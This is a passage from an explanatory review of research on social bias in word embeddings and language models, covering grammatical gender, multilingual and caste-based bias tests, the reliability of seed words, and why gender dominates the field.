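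Five languages account for a third of the tests in the worldwide review by Gamboa and colleagues. About 70% of the tests are in languages that rank in the top two classes for available text and tools. Of the 35 most widely spoken languages in the world, five have fewer than ten tests (such as Bengali and Indonesian), nine have fewer than five (such as Swahili), and five have none (such as Hausa and Javanese). The researchers didn't search non-English databases, so they may have missed work published in other languages.

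Of the 106 papers, 92 (87%) study gender. All of them examine only representational harm. Gamboa and colleagues explain that most languages lack the labelled data needed to build systems that allocate anything, so researchers have little allocational harm to measure yet.

### When every noun has a gender

In Spanish, German and many other languages, every noun belongs to a grammatical class such as masculine or feminine, and articles and adjectives have to match it. The word for moon is feminine in Spanish ("la luna") and masculine in German ("der Mond"), so the class has little to do with the moon itself. But it does affect the vectors, because "luna" and "mujer" (woman) both keep appearing near "la" and feminine adjectives, which makes their vectors more similar.

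*How does Grammatical Gender Affect Noun Representations in Gender-Marking Languages?* (Gonen, Kementchedjhieva and Goldberg, 2019) found that nouns of the same grammatical gender lie closer together, and that debiasing methods don't remove the effect. *Grammatical gender associations outweigh topical gender bias in crosslinguistic word embeddings* (2020) found that grammatical gender can have a larger effect than the stereotypes researchers are looking for.

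Grammatical gender can reverse the result of a test. Psychologists find that people in Poland associate science with men, but an early WEAT on Polish vectors, which used a list of science words that included feminine nouns, linked science with women.

Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan (2022), in *Measuring Gender Bias in Word Embeddings of Gendered Languages*, tried to remove the grammar and keep the stereotypes. They used fastText vectors for five languages and followed these steps for each:

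1. Collect 6,000 masculine and feminine nouns for things, leaving out people and animals.
2. Train a linear classifier to tell the two classes apart. This gives a direction d that separates them.
3. Subtract every word's component along d, as in neutralising.
4. Train a new classifier on the changed vectors, and repeat until it does no better than guessing.

The repetition matters because the classifiers, which were over 96% accurate at first, still averaged 75% after one round and fell to about 50% over 15 rounds.

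Grammatical gender can hide a stereotype, as in this invented Spanish example. Suppose the first number in each word's vector reflects grammatical gender and the second reflects social gender. "Mujer" (woman) is (−0.5, −0.7), "hombre" (man) is (0.5, 0.7), and "fuerza" (strength), a feminine noun, is (−0.6, 0.1). The dot product of "fuerza" is 0.23 with "mujer" and −0.23 with "hombre", so the word appears to be associated with women. Without the first number, the dot products are −0.07 and 0.07, so the word is slightly associated with men.

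In the real Spanish vectors, the effect size for "fuerza" started at 1.0 toward female words and ended at −0.01, which is neutral. Grammar explained the word's female lean, and there was no underlying male stereotype.

The table below gives WEAT effect sizes before and after the procedure. Positive numbers in the science and career columns mean the vectors link men with science (as opposed to the humanities) or careers (as opposed to family). The grammar columns show how strongly feminine nouns for things are associated with words such as "mother", and masculine ones with words such as "father".

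| Language | Science, before | Science, after | Career, before | Career, after | Grammar, before | Grammar, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.77 | 1.14 | 1.82 | 0.40 |
| German | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 1.55 | 0.30 |
| Italian | −0.01 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 1.79 | 0.58 |
| Polish | −0.26 | −0.07 | 0.59 | 0.91 | 1.85 | 1.34 |
| Spanish | −0.32 | 0.04 | 1.31 | 1.52 | 1.83 | 1.23 |

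All ten stereotype scores rose after the procedure, by 0.24 on average, so grammar seems to have been hiding some of the bias. But the science scores are still weak. Only the German one is statistically significant, and the Polish and Spanish ones are close to zero.

Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan suggest that they removed only part of the grammar in Polish and Spanish, where the grammar scores are still above 1.2. Scores that high are hard to reconcile with classifiers that do no better than guessing. The grammar score, like a linear classifier, measures nouns along a single direction, so a classifier should also be able to separate masculine from feminine nouns. The most likely explanation is that the nouns in the grammar test aren't typical of the thousands used for training, since they come from a short list of matched pairs, such as the Italian words for "molecule" and "atom".

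Gonen and colleagues changed the text before training so that the words around a noun no longer showed its grammatical gender. This worked for German and Italian, but it requires careful use of software that can analyse each language's word forms.

### Two words for every job

Removing grammatical gender makes sense for a word like "moon", but in job titles it tells the reader the person's gender. In Spanish, "enfermera" is a female nurse and "enfermero" a male one, so each word's embedding should lean toward its own gender. In *Examining Gender Bias in Languages with Grammatical Gender*, Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2019) therefore asked whether the two forms lean equally far toward their respective genders.

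They first built an ordinary gender axis from pairs such as "mujer" and "hombre", and a grammatical axis from about 6,000 common nouns. The cosine between the axes was 0.389, so they overlap but are far from identical. Subtracting the overlap leaves an axis for meaning:

semantic axis = gender axis − (gender axis · grammatical axis) × grammatical axis

On this axis, most Spanish nouns for things lie near the middle. The two forms of a job title lie on opposite sides, with the feminine form farther from the middle. When Zhou and colleagues aligned the Spanish vectors with English ones, "abogado" (male lawyer) was closer to "lawyer" than "abogada" (female lawyer) was.

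Gender bias in word vectors affects translation from English to Spanish. The researchers gave the vectors an English job title and an adjective whose Spanish form showed which gender they wanted, then checked how high the right word ranked. A score of 1 means it always came first. Masculine forms scored 0.69 and feminine forms 0.21. The best remedy was to debias the English vectors, align the two languages, and then move the masculine and feminine forms of each job title to equal distances from the middle. That changed the scores to 0.64 and 0.35, still a large gap.

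Part of this gap may come from the way people use the masculine form. Gamboa and colleagues give an example from Icelandic, where the usual word for a nurse of either sex is grammatically masculine, although a feminine word exists. A word used for both sexes will lie nearer the middle and nearer its English equivalent. The asymmetry can still do harm, because a translation program would tend to translate the word for a female lawyer into the masculine form.

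All of these methods were made for static embeddings. *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts* extended the approach to BERT-style models of Spanish and French. Bland template sentences gave a cleaner grammatical axis than sentences from Wikipedia, and subtracting the average feminine noun embedding from the average masculine one worked better than training a classifier. According to the paper, EuroGEST, a test of gender stereotypes in 30 European languages, still does not distinguish grammatical from social gender.

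*Bias Beyond English* (2025) reports stronger gender bias in Russian than in Thai or Indonesian. It suggests grammar as the cause, since even Russian verbs can show whether the speaker is a man or a woman. That is plausible, but these languages also differ in their speakers' cultures and in the text available for training, and comparing a few languages can't separate these causes.

### Translating the association test

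Lauscher and Glavaš (2019), in *Are We Consistently Biased?*, translated the WEAT into German, Spanish, Italian, Russian, Croatian and Turkish. A program produced a first version and native speakers corrected it. If a word had masculine and feminine forms, such as German "Freund" and "Freundin" (friend), the translation included both.

The researchers dropped every test in which too many words had no vectors. This removed all three race tests and the age test, because most of the American names in them don't appear in the vocabularies of other languages. A German test would need names associated with groups that face prejudice in Germany.

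The race tests might have shown little anyway. The comparison between languages used fastText vectors trained on Wikipedia, and none of the three tests was significant in the English version of these. GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia gave effect sizes of 1.16 to 1.40 for the same tests.

These are the effect sizes for four of the six tests that remained:

| Language | Flowers and insects | Male and female names, careers | Mathematics and arts | Science and arts |
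|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.67 | 1.83 | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| German | 1.36 | 1.59 | 0.46 | 0.05 |
| Spanish | 1.47 | 1.67 | 1.47 | 1.16 |
| Italian | 1.28 | 1.72 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Croatian | 1.45 | 1.83 | 0.72 | 0.13 |
| Russian | 1.28 | 1.87 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| Turkish | 1.21 | 1.85 | −0.88 | 1.72 |

The career scores are high in every language tested, but Lauscher and Glavaš kept the English names. The Turkish score of 1.85 therefore reflects how Turkish text describes people called Paul and Lisa, many of them presumably foreign celebrities, and is weak evidence about how it describes Turkish men and women.

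Lauscher and Glavaš conclude from the low German scores that German texts are less biased than texts in other languages. The grammar experiments give good reason to doubt this. Including both "Freund" and "Freundin" balances words for people, but "Wissenschaft" (science) is feminine and has no masculine counterpart. The Spanish scores also differ between studies. Science scored 1.16 in their study and −0.32 in Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan's first measurement. Both used fastText, but their word lists and some of their training text differed. When scores vary this much, a ranking of languages by bias means very little.

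Many sentence-based tests compare two sentences that differ in one word, such as "He was timid" and "She was timid". Finnish has one pronoun for both "he" and "she", so the two sentences become identical. In French, more than one word can change. "Women talk a lot" and "Men talk a lot" can become "Les femmes sont bavardes" and "Les hommes sont bavards", where the adjective changes along with the noun. Researchers have had to replace the Finnish pronouns with names and reword the French sentences.

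Gamboa and colleagues found that 61 of their 106 papers adapted an existing test at least in part. They also looked at how well researchers had documented cultural differences. Of the 124 tests in the papers (before splitting them by language), 45 came with an explicit account of these differences. Another 65 involved people who knew the culture, such as local annotators, but the papers didn't record which problems came up or how researchers solved them. For the other 14, there was no sign that researchers had considered culture.

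### Names from Kosovo and Turkey

The relevant social groups also vary with the language. Researchers in Sweden and South Korea have combined race with ethnicity and nationality in one category, because they considered racism in the American sense less relevant there. Researchers have also added household registration, which ties a person's access to services to a place, to tests for China, and marital status and family structure to tests for Korea.

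In 2021, researchers in Switzerland built a WEAT around local migrant groups. They compared 16 of the most common first names in German-speaking Switzerland, such as Peter and Ursula, with 16 names common in Kosovo, North Macedonia and Turkey, the three largest countries of origin in Europe outside the EU. The number of names from each country roughly reflected its share. In German fastText vectors, the Swiss names were significantly closer to pleasant words (p = 0.002), with an effect size of 1.03.

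Two more tests, one for men and one for women, compared words such as "salary" and "career" with words such as "unemployed" and "welfare". Both again found a significant bias against the migrant names, but the effect sizes were only 0.02 and 0.05. These results are inconsistent, because with eight names on each side, a gap that small should be indistinguishable from chance. The same work also reports some effect sizes above 3 for Italian and Swedish, although the WEAT's maximum is 2.0. The experiment is therefore more useful for choosing which names to test than for measuring how strong the bias is.

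The meaning of "foreign" also depends on the names used. The Swedish version used Afghan, Indian and Syrian names in proportion to the population. For Italian, the researchers found no official data and took popular foreign names, including Kevin, Jennifer and William, from a baby-name website. Both tests found a bias, but they probably did not measure the same prejudice.

The researchers also tested Romansh, a Swiss language with fewer than 4,000 Wikipedia articles at the time, and found a bias in only one of five tests. They suggest that less text on fewer topics leads to less bias. But it also leads to poor vectors, as happened with "xe" in English, so the other four results could mean either that there was no bias or that the poor vectors hid it.

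### Caste and religion in Hindi

Caste is a system of inherited social rank in India, and surnames often reveal it. Malik, Dev and colleagues (2021) used surnames to test for caste bias in Hindi GloVe vectors in *Socially Aware Bias Measurements for Hindi Language Representations*. They drew the lower-caste names at random from a government list and avoided names that are also occupations, such as "kumhar", which is both a caste name and the word for a potter. They tested for bias against Muslims similarly, using Hindu and Muslim surnames as well as religious terms.

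Researchers studying bias in Hindi word embeddings ran most tests twice, once with word lists translated from the English WEAT and once with lists they had written for Hindi. Translation was difficult because Hindi has no single word for "cousin" and uses the same pronoun for "he" and "she". It marks gender in verbs and adjectives instead ("went" is "gaya" for a man and "gayi" for a woman).

| Test | Translated lists | Lists written for Hindi |
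|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and arts, by gender | 0.94 | 1.12 |
| Science and arts, by gender | 0.27 | 1.13 |
| Positive and negative adjectives, by caste | 0.72 | 1.52 |
| The same adjectives, by religious terms | 1.05 | 1.28 |
| The same adjectives, by Hindu and Muslim surnames | 0.93 | 1.55 |
| The same adjectives, by urban and rural jobs | −0.08 | 1.58 |

The Hindi lists gave a higher score than the translated lists every time. Malik and colleagues take this as evidence that translated lists miss bias, and the translated lists did find no significant bias for science and rural jobs. But a higher score isn't necessarily more accurate. The researchers say they wrote their own lists because the translated ones hadn't shown significant bias, and someone who keeps looking for words until a bias appears will usually find some. The comparison would have been fairer if people who didn't know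 the purpose of the test had chosen the words.

The results on caste and religion don't depend on this, because the translated lists also gave significant scores for both. These results are good evidence that Hindi vectors contain biases that no English test would have covered.

Debiasing is also harder for caste because the usual method needs pairs such as "she" and "he", and castes don't come in pairs. When the researchers drew an axis between one lower-caste name and one upper-caste name, the result depended on which names they picked.

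*Global Voices, Local Biases* (2023) tested for the same Indian biases in English, Bengali, Urdu, Punjabi, Marathi and Telugu. Most of the biases were not significant in any of these languages. The paper concludes that the stereotypes in Hindi aren't equally present in other Indian languages. That may be true, and it would be surprising if Urdu, which many Muslims speak, had the same associations with Islam as Hindi. But several of these languages have much less training text than Hindi, so lower-quality word vectors could also explain the results.

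Later work has moved from word lists to sentences. Sahoo, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) built *IndiBias*, a set of 800 sentence pairs in Hindi and English, partly by filtering and translating an American test. The pairs cover caste, religion, region, gender, age, physical appearance and occupation. The ten language models they tested showed more bias on most of the combinations of groups examined.

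Building tests this way takes local knowledge and a lot of work. *Fairness in Language Models Beyond English* (2023), a survey, argues that nobody can do it for every language and culture, so the field needs methods that don't require a new dataset each time. It mentions one such method, by Kaneko and colleagues, which generates tests from texts already translated into several languages and agrees well with human judgments. So far that method measures only gender bias. All seven multilingual datasets in the survey's table also cover gender, and none covers caste or religion.

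## Why has gender received most of the attention?

Gender is easier to measure than most attributes, researchers already have data and methods for studying it, and gender bias has its own workshop. Some critics add that researchers notice certain kinds of unfairness and overlook others. These explanations can all be true, but each fits some gaps in the research better than others.

### Good pairs and bad seeds

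Measures of bias in word vectors depend on seed words, and gender has unusually good ones. "He" and "she" are extremely common, and the words in a pair such as "king" and "queen" differ in little besides gender. Researchers who study other groups often have to use rare names, words with several meanings (such as "black" and "straight") or disputed terms. Most bias measures also compare only two groups, as *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement* (2022) notes, which suits gender as most researchers define it.

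In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) tested how much the choice of seed words matters. They collected 178 seed sets from 18 highly cited papers and tried them on word2vec vectors trained on *New York Times* articles, Wikipedia articles and two genres of book reviews. They trained the vectors 20 times on different random samples of each collection to see how much the results varied by chance.

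One experiment shuffled the pairs, which can change the axis because it comes from the differences within pairs. Suppose each vector has two numbers, one for gender and one for royalty, with "man" at (1, 0), "woman" at (−1, 0), "king" at (1, 3) and "queen" at (−1, 3). With the usual pairs, both differences are (2, 0), so all of the variation is in gender. Pairing "man" with "queen" and "king" with "woman" gives differences of (2, −3) and (2, 3). Now 69% of the variation is in royalty, and principal component analysis returns a royalty axis.

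Something similar happened in the *New York Times* vectors. The original gender pairs gave one dominant direction, and the shuffled pairs did not. But for pairs about social class, such as "richest" and "poorest", the shuffled pairs gave a direction that explained more of the variation than the direction from the intended pairs did, so the intended pairs probably don't measure class very well.

A second test measured how well an axis separates the two seed sets that define it. Antoniak and Mimno ranked the whole vocabulary along the axis and took the difference between the average ranks of the two sets, scaled to run from 0 to 1. They call this coherence. These are the highest and lowest scores they list for published seed sets, using the Wikipedia vectors:

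| Seed sets | Coherence |
|---|---|
| Career and family words | 0.933 |
| "Asian" and "Caucasian", with related words | 0.910 |
| Female and male relatives, such as "sister" and "brother" | 0.909 |
| Rarer gendered words, such as "countrywoman" and "countryman" | 0.375 |
| Asian and Chinese surnames | 0.110 |
| Black and white surnames | 0.050 |

The surnames did badly partly because some, such as "Harris" and "Robinson", are on both the Black and the white lists. But explicit words for race did as well as words for relatives, and rare gendered words did much worse than either. Gender's advantage is therefore that it has many common, unambiguous words to choose from, though researchers can lose that advantage by choosing carelessly.

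Even ordinary words for women gave inconsistent results. Antoniak and Mimno took six published sets of "female" seeds and measured how close each was to unpleasant words. The sets roughly agreed in reviews of romance novels but varied widely in reviews of history and biography. A scholar asking which genre portrays women more negatively could get different answers depending on the set. One of the six consisted of jobs and roles such as "nanny" and "socialite", so the set itself contained stereotypes.

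Van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Badder Seeds*, repeated the study with their own code and confirmed most of its findings. The main exception was the finding that an axis explains less variation when its two seed sets are similar, which held for the newspaper and Wikipedia text but not for the book reviews.

### Comparing vectors with surveys

Vectors may also contain better information about gender than about other attributes, which would add to the measurement problem with seed words. In *When do Word Embeddings Accurately Reflect Surveys on our Beliefs about People?*, Joseph and Morgan (2020) asked 247 people about 57 identities, such as "doctor", "thug" and "sister". Each identity got 15 responses on 17 dimensions: age, gender, goodness, strength, activity, five racial or ethnic groups, and links to seven institutions such as medicine and the family. Joseph and Morgan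 then checked how well 12 ready-made embeddings matched the average answers.

Across all conditions, the average correlation between the embedding measures and four sets of survey data was 0.32. The dimension being measured affected the correlation more than the choice of embedding or formula did. Associations with institutions matched the surveys best, and gender matched much better than race or age. Joseph and Morgan cite a similar earlier result from the study of 100 years of stereotypes, where the correlation with surveys was 0.65 for gender and 0.15 for ethnicity.

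Pronouns seem to matter a great deal for measuring gender. When Joseph and Morgan built the gender axis from the words on the survey's scale instead of words such as "he" and "she", the correlation fell by about 0.5. Using the scale's words did little harm on the other dimensions.

They also found that a dimension's accuracy depends on how much the identities differ on it in the survey (a correlation of 0.91). There is a simple statistical reason to expect this. If an embedding's positions are people's average beliefs plus random error, then:

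correlation = spread of beliefs / √(spread of beliefs² + spread of error²)

With an error of 1, the correlation is 0.95 when the spread is 3 and 0.45 when the spread is 0.5, although the embedding is equally accurate in both cases.

The choice of identities therefore affects the result. Twelve of the 57 identities are male or female by definition, including "brother" and "lady", but only six name a race, ethnicity or nationality. Joseph and Morgan acknowledge that a list of heavily racialised identities without gendered ones might well reverse the order. So their study is good evidence that standard methods work better for gender on a list like theirs, but weaker evidence that text contains less information about race.

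Rozado suggests a similar explanation. In his Google News vectors, the positions of jobs on a gender axis closely tracked the share of women in them, while positions on a political axis only loosely tracked the political donations of people in those jobs. However, his results for age, class and looks were consistent across all seven of his embeddings, and words such as "young" and "rich" are common. Measurement problems can explain much of the gap in attention between gender and race, but they do little to justify neglecting age and class.

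### Gender as a stand-in

Some researchers say they study gender because it is convenient. According to Ghosh and Wilson, these researchers most often cite the existence of large datasets with gender labels. Others treat gender as an example of bias in general. Kaneko and colleagues, for instance, called it "a running example" in a 2022 paper on contextual embeddings and left other biases to future work.

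Precedent reinforces the focus on gender. Seven of the 18 papers that Antoniak and Mimno examined reused seed words from earlier research on bias, most often from the two founding papers. Rozado also thinks researchers may have followed the pioneers, who happened to start with gender. Reusing a word list makes results comparable and saves work, so a new paper on gender is easier to produce than one on disability.

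Using gender as a stand-in is reasonable only if methods that work for gender also work for other biases. In *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques*, Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2021) tested this by applying five debiasing techniques to four language models and measuring gender, racial and religious bias. They used three tests, including the sentence version of WEAT, and StereoSet, which counts how often a model prefers a stereotyped sentence to one that contradicts the stereotype. They concluded that the techniques work less consistently for biases other than gender.

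Their results for BERT and GPT-2 on these two tests are more mixed. The table shows how many techniques reduced the measured bias. (One of the five can't be scored on the association test, because it changes what a model writes and not its vectors.)

| Model and test | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, StereoSet | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| GPT-2, StereoSet | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| BERT, association test | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
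| GPT-2, association test | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

Debiasing works better for race than for gender in three of the four rows. The last row means little for gender, because the test found no significant gender bias in GPT-2 before debiasing, and some of the other changes are tiny. Still, these figures don't show that debiasing is generally harder for race.

The results show that a technique's success on gender is a poor guide to its success on race. Iterative nullspace projection, which removes an attribute in repeated rounds, worked best for gender in BERT, cutting the average effect size on the association test from 0.620 to 0.204. For race, it raised the effect size slightly, from 0.620 to 0.639. Swapping words in the training text made BERT's gender score worse and its race score better.

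Word lists may be part of the reason. *An Empirical Analysis of Parameter-Efficient Methods for Debiasing Pre-Trained Language Models* (2023) also found weaker results for race and religion, using methods that retrain a small part of a model on text with swapped words. It notes that the lists for race and religion are shorter than the gender list and contain more ambiguous words. Swapping is also less natural for religion, because changing "church" to "mosque" can produce a sentence about an Easter service at a mosque, while changing "he" to "she" usually leaves a sensible sentence. Meade and colleagues got their best overall results from Self-Debias, which uses a written description of the bias instead of a word list.

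When a debiasing method fails on gender, that result may generalize to other groups better than a success would. Gonen and Goldberg showed that gender could still be recovered from word embeddings after debiasing, even though gender has the best seed words. This is a good reason to doubt similar methods for groups with worse seed words.

### A workshop and a competition

Gender bias also has its own workshop series, which most other types of bias lack. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) has published the proceedings of six workshops since 2019. *The 4th Workshop on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2022) reports 33 submissions, up from 18 or 19 for each earlier edition, and *The 6th Workshop on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports 58. According to a University of Stuttgart news item, *Agnieszka Faleńska to co-organize the 7th Workshop on Gender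 Bias in NLP* (2026), the seventh is scheduled alongside a larger conference in Hengqin, China, that runs from 6 to 10 November 2026.

The first workshop also ran a competition to build programs that work out whom a pronoun refers to without favouring either gender. According to *Gendered Ambiguous Pronoun (GAP) Shared Task* (2019), 263 teams entered. Events like this give researchers a dataset, a deadline and somewhere to publish, which makes gender a safer subject to study.

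The workshop can't have started the imbalance, though. It first met in August 2019, and nearly all the papers Rozado had found that April already mentioned gender. More likely, the workshop grew out of the early interest in gender and then helped sustain it.

The workshop could also have a large effect on the counts. Its page in the ACL's archive, *Workshop on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing (GeBNLP)*, lists 80 items from the four editions up to 2022. Gupta and colleagues searched that archive and counted 114 papers on gender and 36 on race by the end of 2023. If all 80 items were among the 114, only 34 papers on gender would remain, about as many as on race. This is an extreme assumption, and many of the papers would have appeared elsewhere if the workshop hadn't existed. But one venue could plausibly account for a good part of gender's lead in that review.

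The workshop's scope has since widened, and the 2025 proceedings include papers on age, nationality and disability, and on languages such as Nepali, Twi and Amharic. Some research on neglected groups now appears under the heading of gender bias.

### Two accounts of researchers' blind spots

Rozado thinks researchers' politics may play a part. He cites studies showing that Democrats far outnumber Republicans in most departments at elite American universities, and argues that liberals are especially sensitive to discrimination against women and ethnic minorities. Researchers may therefore look for bias against women and miss bias against conservatives, boys, or working-class and middle-class people. He writes that he, too, is "almost certainly infused with biases", and suggests that people with opposing views should work on studies together.

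This could explain why none of the 28 papers in his review considered that vectors might be biased against men. But he admits that it doesn't explain the neglect of religious minorities, whom a liberal academic would presumably want to protect. It also doesn't explain why papers on gender outnumber those on race by two or three to one, since liberal researchers should care about racism at least as much as sexism. Politics seems more likely to affect which group within an attribute researchers worry about than which attribute they choose.

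Ghosh and Wilson think researchers concentrate on identities recognised worldwide and interpret them from a Western perspective, for example by using American employment figures to study gender and jobs. They quote a 2024 paper by Dammu and colleagues, which describes race and gender as "dimensions that dominate Western public discourse". In their view, this leaves little attention for caste, speech disabilities, lesser-known dialects and most communities in the Global South.

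That is a convincing explanation for the scarcity of work on caste, which few Western researchers encounter. It is less convincing for disability, which Western countries have laws about, and it doesn't explain why gender is studied more than race. The imbalance also persists in research beyond English, since 87% of the multilingual papers that Gamboa and colleagues reviewed study gender.

The counts may also leave out some of the work that seems to be missing. Ghosh and Wilson acknowledge that their search missed a 2023 study of how image generators portray South Asia, because its title didn't contain "bias", "harm" or "stereotype".

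Both accounts of the researchers' motives are inferred from a gap in the literature, which could also come from a lack of data or from habit. Neither is based on evidence about the researchers, such as their politics, where they grew up or why they chose their subjects.

### Is the concentration reasonable?

Some areas, especially translation, give researchers good reason to study gender more than other attributes. English lets a writer mention a lawyer without specifying gender, but a program translating into Spanish usually has to choose between "abogado" and "abogada", while it never has to specify the lawyer's race. Van der Wal and colleagues cite evidence that translation systems turn gender-neutral terms into the majority gender, which can amplify existing bias.

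A translation program may choose the wrong gender even when the original contains a pronoun. One paper that Ghosh and Wilson quote gives the example "The doctor told the nurse that she had been busy". A human translator would take "she" to be the doctor, but a program trained on text in which most doctors are men might still use the masculine form for "doctor". Mistakes like this can happen whenever a text mentions someone's job, so they deserve a lot of research.

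The argument is weaker for tests of association in word vectors, where nothing forces a program to choose a gender. Another common defence is that gender bias affects half of humanity. This is a reason to study gender, but it can't justify studying gender so much more than age or class, because everyone has an age and a social class, and most people aren't rich.

### Fair on one attribute, unfair on others

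Ghosh and Wilson argue that the imbalance does active harm, because people who face other kinds of discrimination fall further behind when developers make systems fairer mainly to women. They compare this to affirmative action in the United States, which they say has disproportionately benefited white women. They use "fairness gerrymandering", a term from a 2018 paper by Kearns and colleagues, to describe systems that are fair on one or a few attributes but still biased on others.

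Another of their findings makes this less likely. Only 20 of the 189 papers they reviewed recommend how to use the results in real systems, and the reviewers complain that debiasing methods rarely reach products. If they are right, research on gender can't have made products much fairer to women either. The harm would have to come mainly from what developers choose to test, which the review doesn't measure.

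Joseph and Morgan found that Numberbatch, the embedding with the least gender bias in an earlier comparison, was the only one of their twelve whose word positions consistently matched people's beliefs about age. They warn that this could lead to ageism, but their identities include "toddler" and "teenager", and placing toddlers at the young end of an age axis isn't prejudice. Their result on gender is more worrying. In the vectors that Bolukbasi and colleagues had debiased, the correlation between people's beliefs about gender and positions on the gender axis was only 0.05 for the original job titles, but 0.4 for Joseph and Morgan's identities. An embedding can therefore look fair even on gender because of the words chosen for the test.

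Debiasing one attribute can also increase bias in another. Suppose the gender axis is (1, 0) and the age axis is (0.6, 0.8), so they aren't at right angles. A word at (−0.8, 0.6) has a projection of zero on the age axis because its two components cancel out. Removing the gender component leaves (0, 0.6), which has a projection of 0.48 on the age axis. The word is now neutral on gender but leans toward one end of the age axis. If the axes were at right angles, removing the gender component wouldn't change the word's position on the age axis.

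Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, looked for such side effects in ten language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Two of their four techniques remove a bias axis from the model's inner vectors, much as Bolukbasi and colleagues did with word vectors. Of the other two, one edits the model's parameters and one adds an instruction to avoid stereotypes. After targeting one kind of bias, the researchers used StereoSet to measure bias about gender, race, religion and profession. Debiasing sometimes reduced the targeted bias but often increased other biases or made the model less coherent.

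Their test is much less precise for religion than for race. It has 976 examples on race but only 78 on religion, so a single changed answer moves the religion score by 1.3 percentage points. Small shifts in that score are therefore weak evidence of a side effect.

Research on other kinds of machine learning has found the same problem, but the size of the effect is uncertain. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) cites a study by Chen and colleagues in which improving fairness on one attribute reduced it on others in up to 88.3% of cases, and in 57.5% on average. If the side effects were random, about half would be harmful, so the average suggests only a modest tendency to reduce fairness on other attributes. In another study it cites, a 21.05% improvement in fairness on age came with a 1.85% loss on a second attribute, a trade many developers would accept. A third study, on healthcare, achieved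 more balanced improvements by addressing several attributes at once.

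## How has the focus of the research shifted since 2016?

In 2016, researchers looked for bias by comparing the vectors of single words. Many now give a language model a task, such as screening résumés, and compare how it treats different people. Researchers have also become less sure that bias in vectors predicts bias in the programs that use them. Some treat biased vectors as evidence about society. These changes overlap, and the older kinds of work continue.

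| Year | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2016 | Bolukbasi and colleagues find a gender axis in word2vec vectors |
| 2017 | Caliskan and colleagues publish the WEAT, and other researchers use vectors to trace a century of American stereotypes |
| 2018 | ELMo, GPT and BERT bring contextual embeddings into wide use |
| 2019 | May and colleagues extend the WEAT to sentences |
| 2020 | Collections of stereotyped sentences start to replace word lists, and an experiment finds that WEAT scores don't reliably predict biased results |
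| 2022 | A test set for language models reaches 13 kinds of attribute |
| 2024 | Researchers test embedding models as résumé screeners |
| 2026 | An audit covers fourteen language models in the role of recruiter |

### Papers per year

Stańczak and Augenstein counted 83 papers on gender bias at ACL venues in 2019, 107 in 2020 and 40 in 2021. The 2021 count is partial because their search ended before June, and they expected the year to set another record. These three counts add up to 230 papers, but the survey's introduction gives a total of only 224 since 2004.

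The number of non-English papers in Puttick and colleagues' review seems to drop even more sharply, with 6 in 2019, 9 in 2020, 8 in 2021, 9 in 2022 and 1 in 2023. (These add up to 33, one more than the review's total.) The 2023 figure is probably low because of when the reviewers stopped searching. They also found papers through citations, and new papers have had little time to be cited. Submissions to the workshop on gender bias, by contrast, rose between 2022 and 2025.

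Gupta and colleagues searched Scopus, a large index of publications, for "bias" together with "nlp" or "language models", and found that the number of papers grew increasingly fast up to 2023. The search also catches technical uses of "bias" unrelated to people, so it is better evidence of a trend than of the field's size. These counts don't separate research on static vectors from research on language models. The evidence for a shift from static vectors to language models comes from the methods used. Gupta and colleagues found mostly distance measures up to 2019 and a growing use of prompts afterwards.

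### From words to sentences

Contextual embeddings have no fixed vector for each word, so May and colleagues applied the WEAT to bland sentences such as "This is Katie" instead of single words. They called this version the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT).

The table shows some of the effect sizes. The GloVe column uses the average of a sentence's word vectors, and GenSen is a program built to turn a sentence into a single vector. An asterisk marks results significant at the 0.01 level after a correction for the number of tests.

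| Sentence test | GloVe | GenSen | ELMo | GPT | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects, pleasantness | 1.56* | 1.22* | 0.42* | 0.81* | 0.62* |
| European and African American names, pleasantness | 0.52* | 0.97* | −0.38 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Male and female names, career and family | 1.74* | 1.63* | −0.38 | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| Stereotype of the angry Black woman | 0.62* | 1.05* | 0.52 | −0.07 | −0.17 |

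BERT's much lower scores may not mean that it is less biased than GloVe. In the first row, its score for preferring flowers to insects is less than half of GloVe's, although nobody had tried to remove that preference. When the researchers gave BERT single words, that score fell to 0.22 and was no longer significant. A test that doesn't reliably detect such an ordinary association could easily miss one about race.

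Three of the tests compare European and African American names using progressively fewer words, which should weaken the evidence and raise the p-values. GloVe's p-values did rise, from 0.00001 to 0.01, but ELMo's fell from 1 to 0.97 to 0.0001, so the smallest test gave the only significant result for ELMo. May and colleagues suggest that the sentences may affect an encoder's vectors more than their bland wording implies, or that cosine similarity is the wrong way to compare them. They proposed measuring bias in applications instead.

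### From vectors to answers

Many researchers then stopped looking at vectors. Gupta and colleagues give two practical reasons. A large model has many layers, and it's hard to know which one to test. Companies also often keep a model's inner workings private, but anyone with access can read its answers.

The focus shifted in stages. CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, two sentence collections published in 2020, test whether a model rates a stereotyped sentence as more likely than a less stereotyped one. In other tests, a model fills in a blank, as in "___ is a programmer", or answers a question. In the newest tests, researchers often use chatbots much as the public does.

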